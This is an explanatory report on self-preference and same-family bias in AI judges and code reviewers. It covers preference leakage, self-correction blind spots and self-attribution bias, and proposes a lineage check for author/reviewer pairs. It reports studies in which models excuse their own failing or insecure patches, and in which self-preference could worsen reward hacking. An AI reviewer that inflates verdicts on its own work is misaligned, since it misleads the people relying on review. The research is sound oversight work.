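Difficulty can also inflate the ratio. A strong model's few failures tend to be subtle, so any judge would miss more of them. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest group. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 among the hardest programs, where its judgements of its own code could no longer be distinguished from fair ones.

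This grouping uses average difficulty, so it can't correct for a blind spot that only one model has, and GPT-5's ratio probably reflects both favouritism and repeated mistakes. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2, but it didn't eliminate the effect because some of the judges' errors coincided.

### Family preference when every family judges every other

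Two models from the same family can differ greatly in ability, which makes family preference even easier to confuse with quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by having judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from every pair of those families. No judge saw its own answers. The prompts were general, and the experiment included no code tasks or closed models.

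An obvious way to check whether a judge favours its own family is to compare the average points per comparison it gives that family's answers with the average it gives other families' answers, where a win is 1 and a tie is 0.5. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average of 0.620 and other families' answers 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi answers an average of 0.497 and other families' answers 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, the Qwen judge appears strongly biased towards its own family, while the Yi judge appears fair.

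But Qwen's answers were the best on average and Yi's the worst, so Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same answers. The other three families' judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544 on average, while the Qwen judge gave them 0.620, a difference of 0.076. For Yi's answers, the other families' judges averaged 0.421 and the Yi judge gave 0.497, also a difference of 0.076. The two judges favoured their own family equally, but the weakness of Yi's answers had hidden this.

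On average across the four families, a judge gave related models 6.7 percentage points more support than unrelated judges did. Llama had the smallest preference (3.4 points) and Gemma the largest (8.4). Blind human ratings of the answers did not account for the preference. The judges were also inconsistent, and in 55% of cases the winner changed when the two answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties, which prevents a bias toward the first answer from being mistaken for family preference but may also hide some real preference.

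### Judges with no preference, or against themselves

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) carried out the broadest search for exceptions in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored about equally. A judge's vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer in both presentation orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat did so in 74.1% of pairs, and the comparable rate for answers by other models was 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points.

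Eight models significantly favoured themselves, while nine significantly favoured others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others most, at −22.9 points, followed by Hunyuan-A13B (−15.2) and Llama-3.3-70B (−15.1). Grok-4-Fast, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Llama-3.2-3B were near zero. Llama-3.2-3B's score is little evidence of fairness, because the model almost never chose the same answer when the order of the answers was swapped.

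Whether a model favours its own work can depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down in this experiment, where only 3% of the prompts concerned code, but Pombal and colleagues found that it was 1.8 times as likely to excuse failures in its own programs. Gemma 3 12B and 27B favoured their own answers by 18 and 15 points in Yang and colleagues' comparisons, but showed no self-preference on code. A model's fairness on general questions is therefore poor evidence of its fairness as a code reviewer.

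### Recognition or familiarity

Two papers from 2024 proposed different explanations for self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that judges favour their own output because they recognise it. They found that models which were better at identifying their own news summaries also favoured them more. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that judges overrate any text they find predictable, and favour their own because it is the most predictable to them.

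Perplexity measures that predictability. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so it is low for text the model would have been likely to write. The two explanations overlap, since predictable text may be what a model recognises as its own. They differ when another author happens to write like the judge. A judge that favours familiar text would favour that author's work too, while a judge that favours work it recognises as its own would do so only if it mistook the author's work for its own.

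The evidence that judges favour their own work because they recognise it is mixed. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 when judges correctly identified their own programs and 0.72 when they didn't. This difference doesn't show that recognition caused the leniency, because a judge may label a program as its own because the program appears correct, and then pass it for the same reason.

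Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the original news-summary experiment with their matched baseline. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries nearly half the time, but they voted for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often. The apparent self-preference in that experiment therefore disappeared, so recognition was not needed to explain it.

Familiarity is a better explanation for family preference. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the judges' average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from related models and −1.38 for text from unrelated models, equivalent to perplexities of about 2 and 4. After accounting for this difference, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61% but did not disappear. The researchers caution that this is a statistical association. Related models may write text that is both more predictable and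 better in ways the quality measures missed.

Familiarity explains less of the self-preference on code. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar perplexity, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 among the most predictable quarter. Few of the judges' own programs were unpredictable to them, so the test provides little evidence about the other three quarters. They also found that self-preference on code grew with output length, perhaps because long programs are harder to check.

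A simpler explanation is that judges prefer a certain style of code, and their own code is written in it. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested this on short Python exercises without telling the judges who had written each solution. It reports that Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini, a neutral judge, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time, a difference of 11.8 points. But when only one of the two solutions had a docstring, a description at the top of a function, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. It showed no preference for its own solutions over Gemini's, which also had documentation. DeepSeek wrote terse code and preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. After the researchers normalised the code to remove surface differences, no judge's self-preference was significant.

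This fits a small experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations. Both models then showed only a slight self-preference (2.1% and 1.1%). The shared training data probably gave them similar styles and preferences, so each favoured its own answers less.

Disguising the patch helps only if the leniency depends on surface cues. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict is not a reliable alternative. This reduced harmful self-preference in Chen, Wei and colleagues' tests, but with the matched baseline it helped some models and made several Qwen models worse. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not help when models judged whether answers followed instructions.

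### From comparing answers to reviewing one patch

A code reviewer usually judges one patch rather than choosing between two, which probably weakens self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues had open-weight models judge the same instruction-following answers both side by side and one at a time, self-preference was considerably stronger in the side-by-side comparisons. The high rates from two-answer experiments, such as the 50–75% on faulty Python programs, therefore should not serve as estimates of how often a reviewer approves its own bugs.

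The LiveCodeBench ratios are the closest available substitute. In the previous section's example, the author model errs on 10% of tasks and an independent reviewer misses 20% of the bugs, so 2% of patches pass with a defect. If the author model reviewed its own work and was 1.7 times as likely to accept its own failing code, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was, it would miss 34% of the bugs and 3.4% of patches would pass with a defect. With Llama 4 Maverick's ratio of 1.3, the figure would be 2.6%. These figures are rough because judging whether a contest program passes a named test is a better-defined task than finding an unnamed defect in a large code base.

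When a reviewer ranks patches from several models, self-preference can put a faulty patch from its own family first. If all the patches come from one model, an equal bonus for each leaves their order unchanged. In reinforcement learning, however, a preference for particular habits could cause harm even with a single author model, because the training would reward docstrings or a familiar layout as well as correctness. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make this kind of reward hacking worse, but they did not test it.

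A team can check its own reviewer by slightly extending the earlier test on known bugs. It collects working solutions to the same tasks from the reviewer's family and from an unrelated model, then inserts the same bug, the misplaced refund key, into both versions. If the reviewer misses the bug more often in its own family's version, its leniency depends on how the surrounding code looks. If it misses the inserted bug equally often in both but overlooks more of the bugs its own family makes unprompted, the leniency more likely comes from mistakes the models share.

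## Checking that author and reviewer come from different model families

Before each review, a program checks whether the author model and the reviewer come from the same family, and refuses or flags the pair if they do. This is an easier first step than testing both models on a set of known bugs, which a team has to repeat whenever either model changes. A pair that passes may still make the same mistakes, but the check catches the pairs with a known reason to make them.

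Without such a check, a model can easily end up reviewing code written by another model from the same family. *Copilot Code Review Goes GA with Agent Skills and MCP* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example configuration for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, in which gpt-5.6-sol writes the code and the cheaper gpt-5.6-terra reviews it. A rule that only required two different model names would accept this pair.

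### How the check works

1. The coding agent logs which model produced each part of the patch, including the plan and the tests. The best evidence is the model identifier that the provider returns with each response, because a commit trailer may name only the product.
2. The check translates product names into actual models. If a product doesn't reveal its model, the result is "unknown".
3. A lineage table gives each model's developer, its base model and any models whose output it learned from.
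4. The check grades the relation between the reviewer and every model that contributed to the patch, and keeps the closest relation it finds.
5. Depending on that grade, it allows, flags or refuses the review.
6. After the review, it compares the model that actually ran with the one it approved, in case the service switched to another model.

All of this happens outside the review package, so the reviewer itself never needs to see the author model's name.

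The translation in step 2 is often the hardest part. GitHub's Copilot code review offers levels called Lite and Balanced, which GitHub (2026) describes by the depth of the review. An earlier version of the service sent complex pull requests to what GitHub's announcement of the feature called "a higher-reasoning model" (GitHub, 2026). A team that knows only such a label can't tell whether the reviewer is related to the author model, and the answer may differ from one pull request to the next.

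The grades below are ordered from the closest relation between author and reviewer models to the most distant. The actions are suggested defaults, which a team can make stricter for code that moves money or more lenient for documentation.

| Grade | Relation of the reviewer to the author model | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | The same model, in the conversation where it wrote the code | Refuse |
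| Same weights | The same model in a fresh session | Refuse as sole reviewer |
| Inheritance | One model is a fine-tuned version of the other, or learned from its output | Refuse as sole reviewer |
| Same family | Another model from the author model's family | Flag |
| Unknown | The model or its lineage is a secret | Flag |
| Unrelated | No known link | Allow |

For the refund patch, suppose a Claude Sonnet model wrote the retry loop, a Claude Haiku model wrote the test, and a GPT model criticised the plan before any code existed. Another Claude model would count as same family, and so would a GPT reviewer, because a GPT model helped shape the plan. A reviewer known only as "Balanced" would count as unknown. A Gemini model would pass.

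### Preference leakage

The inheritance grade exists because a model can pick up another model's habits even when the two have different developers. Many developers train models on text written by a stronger model, a practice called distillation. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge tends to favour a "student" model if the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data, and calls this undeserved advantage preference leakage. The judge and the generator can be related in three ways: they can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through fine-tuning or training on its output, or both can belong to the same model family.

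In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of a Mistral model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against each other. They did the same with a Qwen model. The preference leakage score compares how often a student wins under its own teacher and under the other student's teacher. For students i and j, where W(i, j) is the rate at which student i wins when j's teacher is the judge, it is the average of two terms:

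[W(i, i) − A(i, j)] / A(i, j) and [W(j, j) − A(j, i)] / A(j, i)

A(i, j) is the mean of W(i, i) and W(i, j). If GPT-4o picks its student in 60% of the comparisons and Gemini picks that same student in 40%, the mean is 50% and the first term is 10/50, or 20%. Both judges see the same answers, so the score is not high just because a student's answers are better.

Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that generated the training data, using Mistral students trained on output from GPT-4o and Gemini. In code review, the student corresponds to the author model and the judge to the reviewer.

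| Where the author model's training data came from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The reviewer itself | 23.6% |
| A model that had learned from the reviewer's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the reviewer's family, same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the reviewer's family, different series | 2.8% |

A check based on developer names would pass every pair in this table, because Mistral made none of the judges. Leakage barely weakened when it passed through an intermediate model, so a lineage table needs to go back more than one generation.

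The effect varied with the model pair and the training method. Between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average score was close to zero (−0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students). Training students to imitate the generator's answers produced the 23.6%, while training them on the generator's preferences between pairs of answers produced 5.2%. Leakage grew with the share of the generator's text in the training data, with no threshold below which it vanished.

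The prompts came from general chat benchmarks, where programming questions showed more leakage than mathematical ones. Li and colleagues think this is because programming questions have more than one acceptable answer. A reviewer's preferences have less influence when it only has to decide whether a refund can be issued twice, so the scores are better evidence for ranking the relations between models than for predicting how many bugs a reviewer will let through.

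### Several authors, secret lineage and a single vendor

When several models contribute to a patch, it is risky to compare the reviewer's family only with that of the model that wrote the most lines. For example, the misplaced refund key is one line, and the mistake behind it may come from the plan. Giving each reviewer only the parts an unrelated model wrote can also miss bugs, because two parts that each look correct can cause a bug together. If every available family has contributed, the check can pick the reviewer whose family had the least influence on the design and flag the review.

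A reviewer that edits the patch ends up judging its own work in the next round. The UT Austin course slides *Models should verify each other* describe a workflow that avoids this. Claude and Codex review each other's changes, but the reviewer has read-only access, so only the model that wrote a change can edit it. Each round also saves a copy of the diff to record which version the reviewer judged. The reviewer's ideas can still enter the patch through written suggestions. If the author model adopts these over several rounds, a second, unrelated reviewer is more independent than the first.

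Undisclosed lineage is harder to deal with because developers seldom publish the sources of their training data. Li and colleagues found few publicly documented pairs of teacher and student. Asking the reviewer doesn't help, since their judges did little better than guessing at recognising their own students' answers. A small text classifier trained on examples from three students identified the right student 82.4% of the time. A team could train a similar classifier on code, but it would need samples from each suspected relative, and similar style doesn't prove common training. Until someone has measured the pair's shared errors on known bugs, the pair should be graded "unknown". Even models with no known link can make nearly the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with models from Google and Writer.

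Companies that allow only one AI vendor may still have access to several model families, because a service such as GitHub Copilot offers models from several developers under a single contract. If the rule does restrict the team to one family, the check should record that the reviewer is related to the author instead of blocking all work. A less closely related model may then be preferable. In Li and colleagues' experiment, judges from an older series showed less leakage than judges from the generator's own series, though an older reviewer will probably also miss more bugs. The team has to rely on tests and, for risky code, a person for the remaining protection.

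A team can also correct the scores that a related reviewer gives. Li and colleagues measured how much more often judges wrongly favored answers from GPT-4's student models than they did competing answers. Calibrating the scores on a separate set of examples reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3, while a prompt meant to reduce the bias left it at 18.3. Calibration can correct inflated scores, but it doesn't find bugs that the reviewer missed.

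### What a second family adds

The broadest comparison of the grades is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who had models solve problems and judge each other's solutions. The study covers 37 open-weight models and nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. It measures the benefit of a reviewer, here called a verifier, by

gain = precision − solver accuracy

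Precision here is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The gain is the improvement a team would get by trying again until the verifier accepts a solution.

Suppose an author model is right 60% of the time. An unrelated reviewer accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, so its precision is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or 82%, a gain of 22 percentage points. A related reviewer that accepts the same share of correct solutions but 60% of the wrong ones has a precision of 0.54/(0.54 + 0.24), or 69%, a gain of nine points.

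For the strongest models in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from checking was largest between different families, smaller within a family and minimal when a model checked its own solutions. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Even without family labels, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when the author's solutions resembled their own.

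Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from checking themselves because they already check their work while solving problems. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The largest model had 72 billion parameters and none of the tasks involved writing code, so the results are better evidence for the order of the grades than for any particular number. The study also counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so some of its cross-family pairs have the same developer. This may understate the benefit of an unrelated verifier.

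GitHub tested a reviewer from a second model family on real programming tasks. In April, Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) reported on Rubber Duck, a feature that adds such a reviewer to GitHub's command-line coding agent. When a Claude model does the work, GPT-5.4 comments after the agent makes a plan, after it makes complex code changes, and after it writes tests but before it runs them. The agent can also ask for help when it gets stuck.

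On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult tasks from open-source projects, GitHub found that adding this reviewer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. For example, if Sonnet solved 44% of tasks and Opus 48%, Sonnet with the reviewer would solve about 47%. On tasks that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the reviewer than alone. In one case, the reviewer flagged that new code had stopped writing a database entry that three other files still read. This would have broken email confirmation without any error message.

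GitHub's results don't include a reviewer from the same family. A fresh Claude session commenting at the same points might have produced part of the gain, since any second look uses extra computation and gives the agent another chance to notice a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of review helps, but not how much of the gain comes from using a different family. GitHub later added a Claude reviewer for sessions led by a GPT model and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5.

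A later test by GitHub is better controlled because it holds the budget constant. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs at $3 per review, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3% at the same price. The share of critical bugs missed fell by about an eighth, from 38.7% to 33.8%. Extra computation can't explain the difference, since the single-model setup could use the same budget for repeated runs.

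The test compares a mixed panel with a uniform one. Comparing a related reviewer with an unrelated one is slightly different and would require breaking down the results by the model that wrote each patch. A mixed panel still has a practical advantage when a team doesn't know which model wrote a patch, because using two families makes it more likely that at least one reviewer is unrelated to the author.

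### The case for a single family

Anthropic relies on one model family for its own product. In March 2026, it introduced a reviewer that sends a team of agents to each pull request, and said it used the reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*). In October, Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang explained how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tries to minimise human review time without causing more reverts (withdrawn changes) or incidents (*How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026).

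Claude writes about 90% of that product's code. According to the summary in @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese news report, Claude first runs the tests and the build, and another agent reads the diff in a fresh context. Once the pull request exists, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and only findings with enough votes become comments. A separate security review follows. Any open finding blocks the merge. A classifier then assigns the change a risk level, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. New features usually go to Anthropic's employees before they reach customers, and the team can switch off a faulty feature without a new release.

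Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is a good result for a process without a second model family, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the AI review rather than the tests, the risk levels or the staged release. Reverts also cover only the defects that somebody noticed. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by a fifth.

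There is still a sound argument for the process, because a compiler or a test on another operating system does not share Claude's misconceptions, and a gradual release limits the damage from a bug that every Claude reviewer has missed. With enough of these protections, a team may gain more from the strongest available reviewer than from one in a different model family. The approach is weakest for bugs such as the double refund, which the author model's own test also misses.

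More review rounds with the same model family are a doubtful substitute for a reviewer from a different family. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to reconsider the approach.

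The critique points out that every reviewer Anthropic describes is a Claude model, and cites the developer's own records as evidence for adding another family. Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed 51 times in five weeks. In 45 of those reviews, the second model reported at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and 29 reviews contained a serious one. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. In one confirmed bug, which closely resembles the refund example, the code counted a refund twice after a timeout at the payment company Stripe. Codex and Grok each found it independently.

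The developer rightly calls the numbers "a signal, not a benchmark". The Claude reviews ran at medium effort. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few bugs were new. A single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious bugs, and a small model extracted the counts from the reports. The second model could only be credited with bugs that Claude had left behind, so Claude might have looked equally valuable if it had gone second. The developer also did not run a second Claude review for comparison.

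According to paddo, Anthropic's team turns every past incident into a test case, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score improves. The team could use the same cases to measure what a reviewer from a second model family adds on Anthropic's code. The comparison would be biased against Claude, however, because an incident joins the set only after the existing Claude reviewers have missed the bug. Adding deliberately inserted defects, or defects from before the current reviewer was in use, would make the comparison fairer.

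### A strong relative or a weaker stranger

Reviewers should be chosen by the share of the author model's own defects they miss. Excluding every reviewer from the author model's family would be a mistake if the unrelated ones were much worse.

In this invented example, a team has collected 60 bugs that its author model made unprompted, along with 100 sound patches. It tries a strong reviewer from the author model's family and a weaker one from another developer.

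| | Strong, related | Weaker, unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed on a public benchmark | 12% | 22% |
| Bugs missed among the author model's own 60 | 21 (35%) | 15 (25%) |
| Sound patches rejected | 8% | 20% |

The related reviewer scores higher on the benchmark but does worse on the author model's own bugs. If it had missed only 12 of those 60 bugs, it would have been the better choice despite coming from the same model family as the author.

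The choice of reviewer also depends on false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches are faulty. The related reviewer passes 35 of these and wrongly rejects 72 of the 900 sound patches, while the unrelated reviewer passes 25 and wrongly rejects 180. The unrelated reviewer prevents ten more escaped defects but makes 108 more false rejections, so it is worth using alone only if an escaped defect does more harm than about eleven false rejections. A defect probably does that much harm in code that pays out refunds, but probably not in code for an internal report.

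The sample of 60 is also too small for a firm conclusion. If both reviewers missed the same nine bugs, then the related reviewer alone missed another 12, and the unrelated one alone missed another six. Two equally good reviewers would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time.

Those nine bugs are also the reason to use both reviewers. A team that acts whenever either reviewer reports a bug misses 15% of the author model's bugs, compared with 25% for the better reviewer alone. Using both requires a second review and produces more false alarms, on up to 28% of sound patches if the two never wrongly reject the same one.

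### The model that merges the findings

When several reviewers produce overlapping reports, another step must merge them into one review. If a model does the merging, as at Cloudflare, the same-family check should cover that model too, because it can discard a finding made only by the reviewer from a different family than the author.

Suppose the unrelated reviewer from the example reports 75% of the author model's bugs, but the merging model comes from the author model's family and wrongly dismisses 30% of the valid reports. Only 0.75 × 0.70, or 52.5%, of the bugs reach the developer. The resulting miss rate of 47.5% is higher than the 35% miss rate of the related reviewer alone.

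Voting creates a similar problem without any merging model. In GitHub's updated service, the Lite level runs four reviewers and publishes a finding only if enough of them report it. Help Net Security notes that a bug that only one reviewer spots can fall below the threshold. If three of the four came from the author model's family, the vote would tend to remove the bugs the team had added the fourth to catch. The Balanced level has three reviewers and the Max level eight, across three models. Both use an additional reviewer to check the findings, which can keep a correct finding that only one reviewer reported.

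| Level | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
| Max | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

The levels differ in the number of reviewers, the models and the way they combine findings, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one of these. GitHub also tested Max on pull requests from GitHub and Microsoft, but tested the other two levels on a larger set that included outside projects.

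A merging model is still useful because about a quarter of the second models' findings in paddo's log were false. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing. The additional reviewer saw in another file that the app already handled this case and dropped the warning. A sensible rule is to let a related model dismiss a finding only with evidence, such as a line of code or a test result, and to keep dismissed findings where a person can read them. Under the stricter process in the UT Austin slides, the model that built the change must answer every numbered finding exactly once, and the reviewer checks the answers in the next round. If they still disagree about a serious defect after the last round, a person decides.

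### Who wrote the answer key

A team that chooses a reviewer by its benchmark score relies on the models that helped make the benchmark. The GitHub tests use ReviewBench, which Zhou and Carderera de Diego present as an open benchmark with correct answers from several kinds of sources (*ReviewBench*, 2026). It consists of 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub built the answer key, or "golden set", by collecting possible findings from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, merging the duplicates, and assessing the rest against common criteria.

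Even if every finding in such a key is correct, the key can favour the models that contributed to it, because it omits any bugs that neither they nor the other sources found. For example, a pull request might have ten real defects, of which models A and B each find six, with three in common. If the key contains A's six findings and one defect that both models missed but a later fix revealed, A's recall is 6/7, or 86%. B gets credit only for the three defects it shares with A, so its recall is 3/7, or 43%, even though both models found 60% of the defects. Other models in A's family would benefit too, to the extent that they find the same bugs.

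ReviewBench partly corrects for this with a second set of measures, where an AI judge decides whether findings outside the key are valid. B could then get credit for its other three findings, unless the judge shares A's blind spots and rejects them. Using the same judge for every reviewer is consistent, but any bias in that judge affects the whole ranking. GitHub compares systems mainly by recall against the fixed key, and the judge cannot correct that measure.

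If models from both families supplied findings for the key, a panel of both would match more of it than either family alone, so some of the 4.9-point gain in the equal-budget result could come from how the key was built. To test this, GitHub or an outside researcher could label each finding with its source and recompute the scores using only findings from human reviewers and later fixes. A team also needs to label its own set of past bugs this way, because bugs that an AI reviewer found will make that reviewer and other models from its family look better than they are.

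## Reviewing in the session that wrote the code or in a fresh one

The same-family check rules out a review in the session where the model wrote the code, and it also rules out the same model as sole reviewer in a fresh session. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same in both sessions. Only the input text differs, so any systematic difference between the verdicts must come from that text.

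### How a model's input marks its own words

A chat model receives a conversation as one stream of text. The program running the model adds markers that label each turn as coming from the user, a tool or the assistant, which is the model itself. The model has no other record of its earlier work, so it can recognise a patch as its own only from the assistant marker before it, or perhaps from its familiar style.

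In the session that produced the refund patch, the task is in a user turn, and the reasoning about timeouts, the patch and the closing summary are in assistant turns. If a developer then asks whether the patch is correct, the model processes all of that before answering. In a fresh session, the developer puts the task and the patch into a user turn, so the same code looks like something the user supplied.

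The marker probably matters because developers train chat models mostly on examples of an assistant responding to users and tools, and rarely on examples of it correcting itself. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in several training datasets. In five widely used ones, the median example contained none. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170.

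### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui then placed the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the given answer is 3. With the wrong answer in its own turn, the model added nothing. With the wrong answer in the user's turn, it explained that the sum is 2. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

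1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own instead of the user's. A drop from 80% to 28%, for example, is a blind spot of 65% (1 − 0.28/0.80). The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open-weight models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct the error but did not do so unprompted.

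Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models. Tsui averaged the difference in internal activity between errors placed in the user's turn and errors placed in the model's own turn, and called the result a "conversational-role direction". Shifting the activity along this direction, towards the state for a user's error, made the models correct more errors in their own turns, even on datasets not used to find the direction.

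The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors and overstates what a reviewer would gain on its own mistakes. When Tsui moved errors that models had really made and left uncorrected to the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to recognise the rest, whichever turn they were in.

A review always includes a request to check the work, but Tsui's main test did not. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) always asked for a check in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning. In some versions they also added an exact copy as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. The copy raised the share of responses that explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points, with significant gains in ten of twelve combinations of model and task. With a plain user message, GPT-4o went from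 40% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 53% to 93%. Repetition alone does not explain this, because a second copy inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 points in the one model tested.

Final answers hardly improved, because the models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong step. That may be harmless in an agent still fixing its code, but it is a failure in a reviewer, whose job is to name the defect. The gains would also be smaller in ordinary use, because the tests included only tasks where the model had failed to correct the error unprompted, with at most 30 tasks per combination.

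Reasoning models showed much less of this problem. Tsui found that their blind spot was near zero or negative, and in a small test by Chen, Su and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected every wrong claim wherever it appeared. Most coding agents now use reasoning models, so the 64.5% figure is a poor estimate for current reviewers.

### The same patch in three positions

*Self-Attribution Bias* tests the effect on code and includes reasoning models. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote patches for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and the projects' tests showed which patches worked. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. A model then rated each patch in the same turn it was written, in a later turn or in a new context.

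In the new context, the ratings separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99, which means a failing patch had a 1% chance of outranking a working one. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (an 8% chance) when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 (an 11% chance) when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

The bias raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, perhaps partly because working patches already scored near the top of the scale. This uneven increase changed the ranking of the patches, which a uniform increase would not have done.

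In a second experiment, on security, the researchers added fake maintainer comments to the code to encourage unsafe practices, such as insecure database queries, and kept only the patches that followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias in its security ratings.

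The effect was much weaker when a model rated another model's code, even if that code was in the rater's own turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, for example, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. This seems to conflict with the blind spot experiments, where models failed to correct planted errors that they had not written. One possible explanation is that a patch has a style that could reveal its true author, while a short sum does not. The tasks also differ, since a model can rate a patch on request without interrupting its own answer.

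Telling the reviewer who wrote the patch had little effect. In a new context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt said "you wrote this", "another model wrote this" or nothing about authorship. Such statements can matter more in other tasks. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that all ten judges rated texts labelled as their own above texts labelled as someone else's. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models abandoned their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when told that a counterargument was their own earlier output.

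The conversations in *Self-Attribution Bias* were short, and the models wrote each patch in a single step. A real coding session can run for hours, and the agent tool may replace older turns with a summary. Nobody has shown whether the bias grows or fades under those conditions.

### Why fixed examples overrate self-review

To test whether an agent can review its own work, a team would normally collect patches with known outcomes and ask the agent to rate them. If people or other models wrote those patches, the test misses most of the agent's bias toward its own work. The team would measure an AUROC of about 0.99, then get about 0.9 when the agent reviews its own patches.

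The approval threshold would be wrong too. Suppose a team approves any patch rated 7 or higher because failing patches in its test set never scored above 6. If the agent rates its own failing patches two points higher, those that would have scored 5 or 6 will be approved. The team would see no problem in its records until the defects surfaced.

A realistic test has the agent write new patches and rate them in the same kind of session that the team will use in production. The earlier test on known bugs also needs that kind of session, because a miss rate measured in fresh sessions is too low for a reviewer that works in the session that wrote the code.

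Self-review in the same session remains tempting because it takes only one more question, and the provider can reuse computation from the conversation. A fresh session has to process its input from the start, but that input is much shorter. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, gives its length as about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical working session.

### Cross-Context Review

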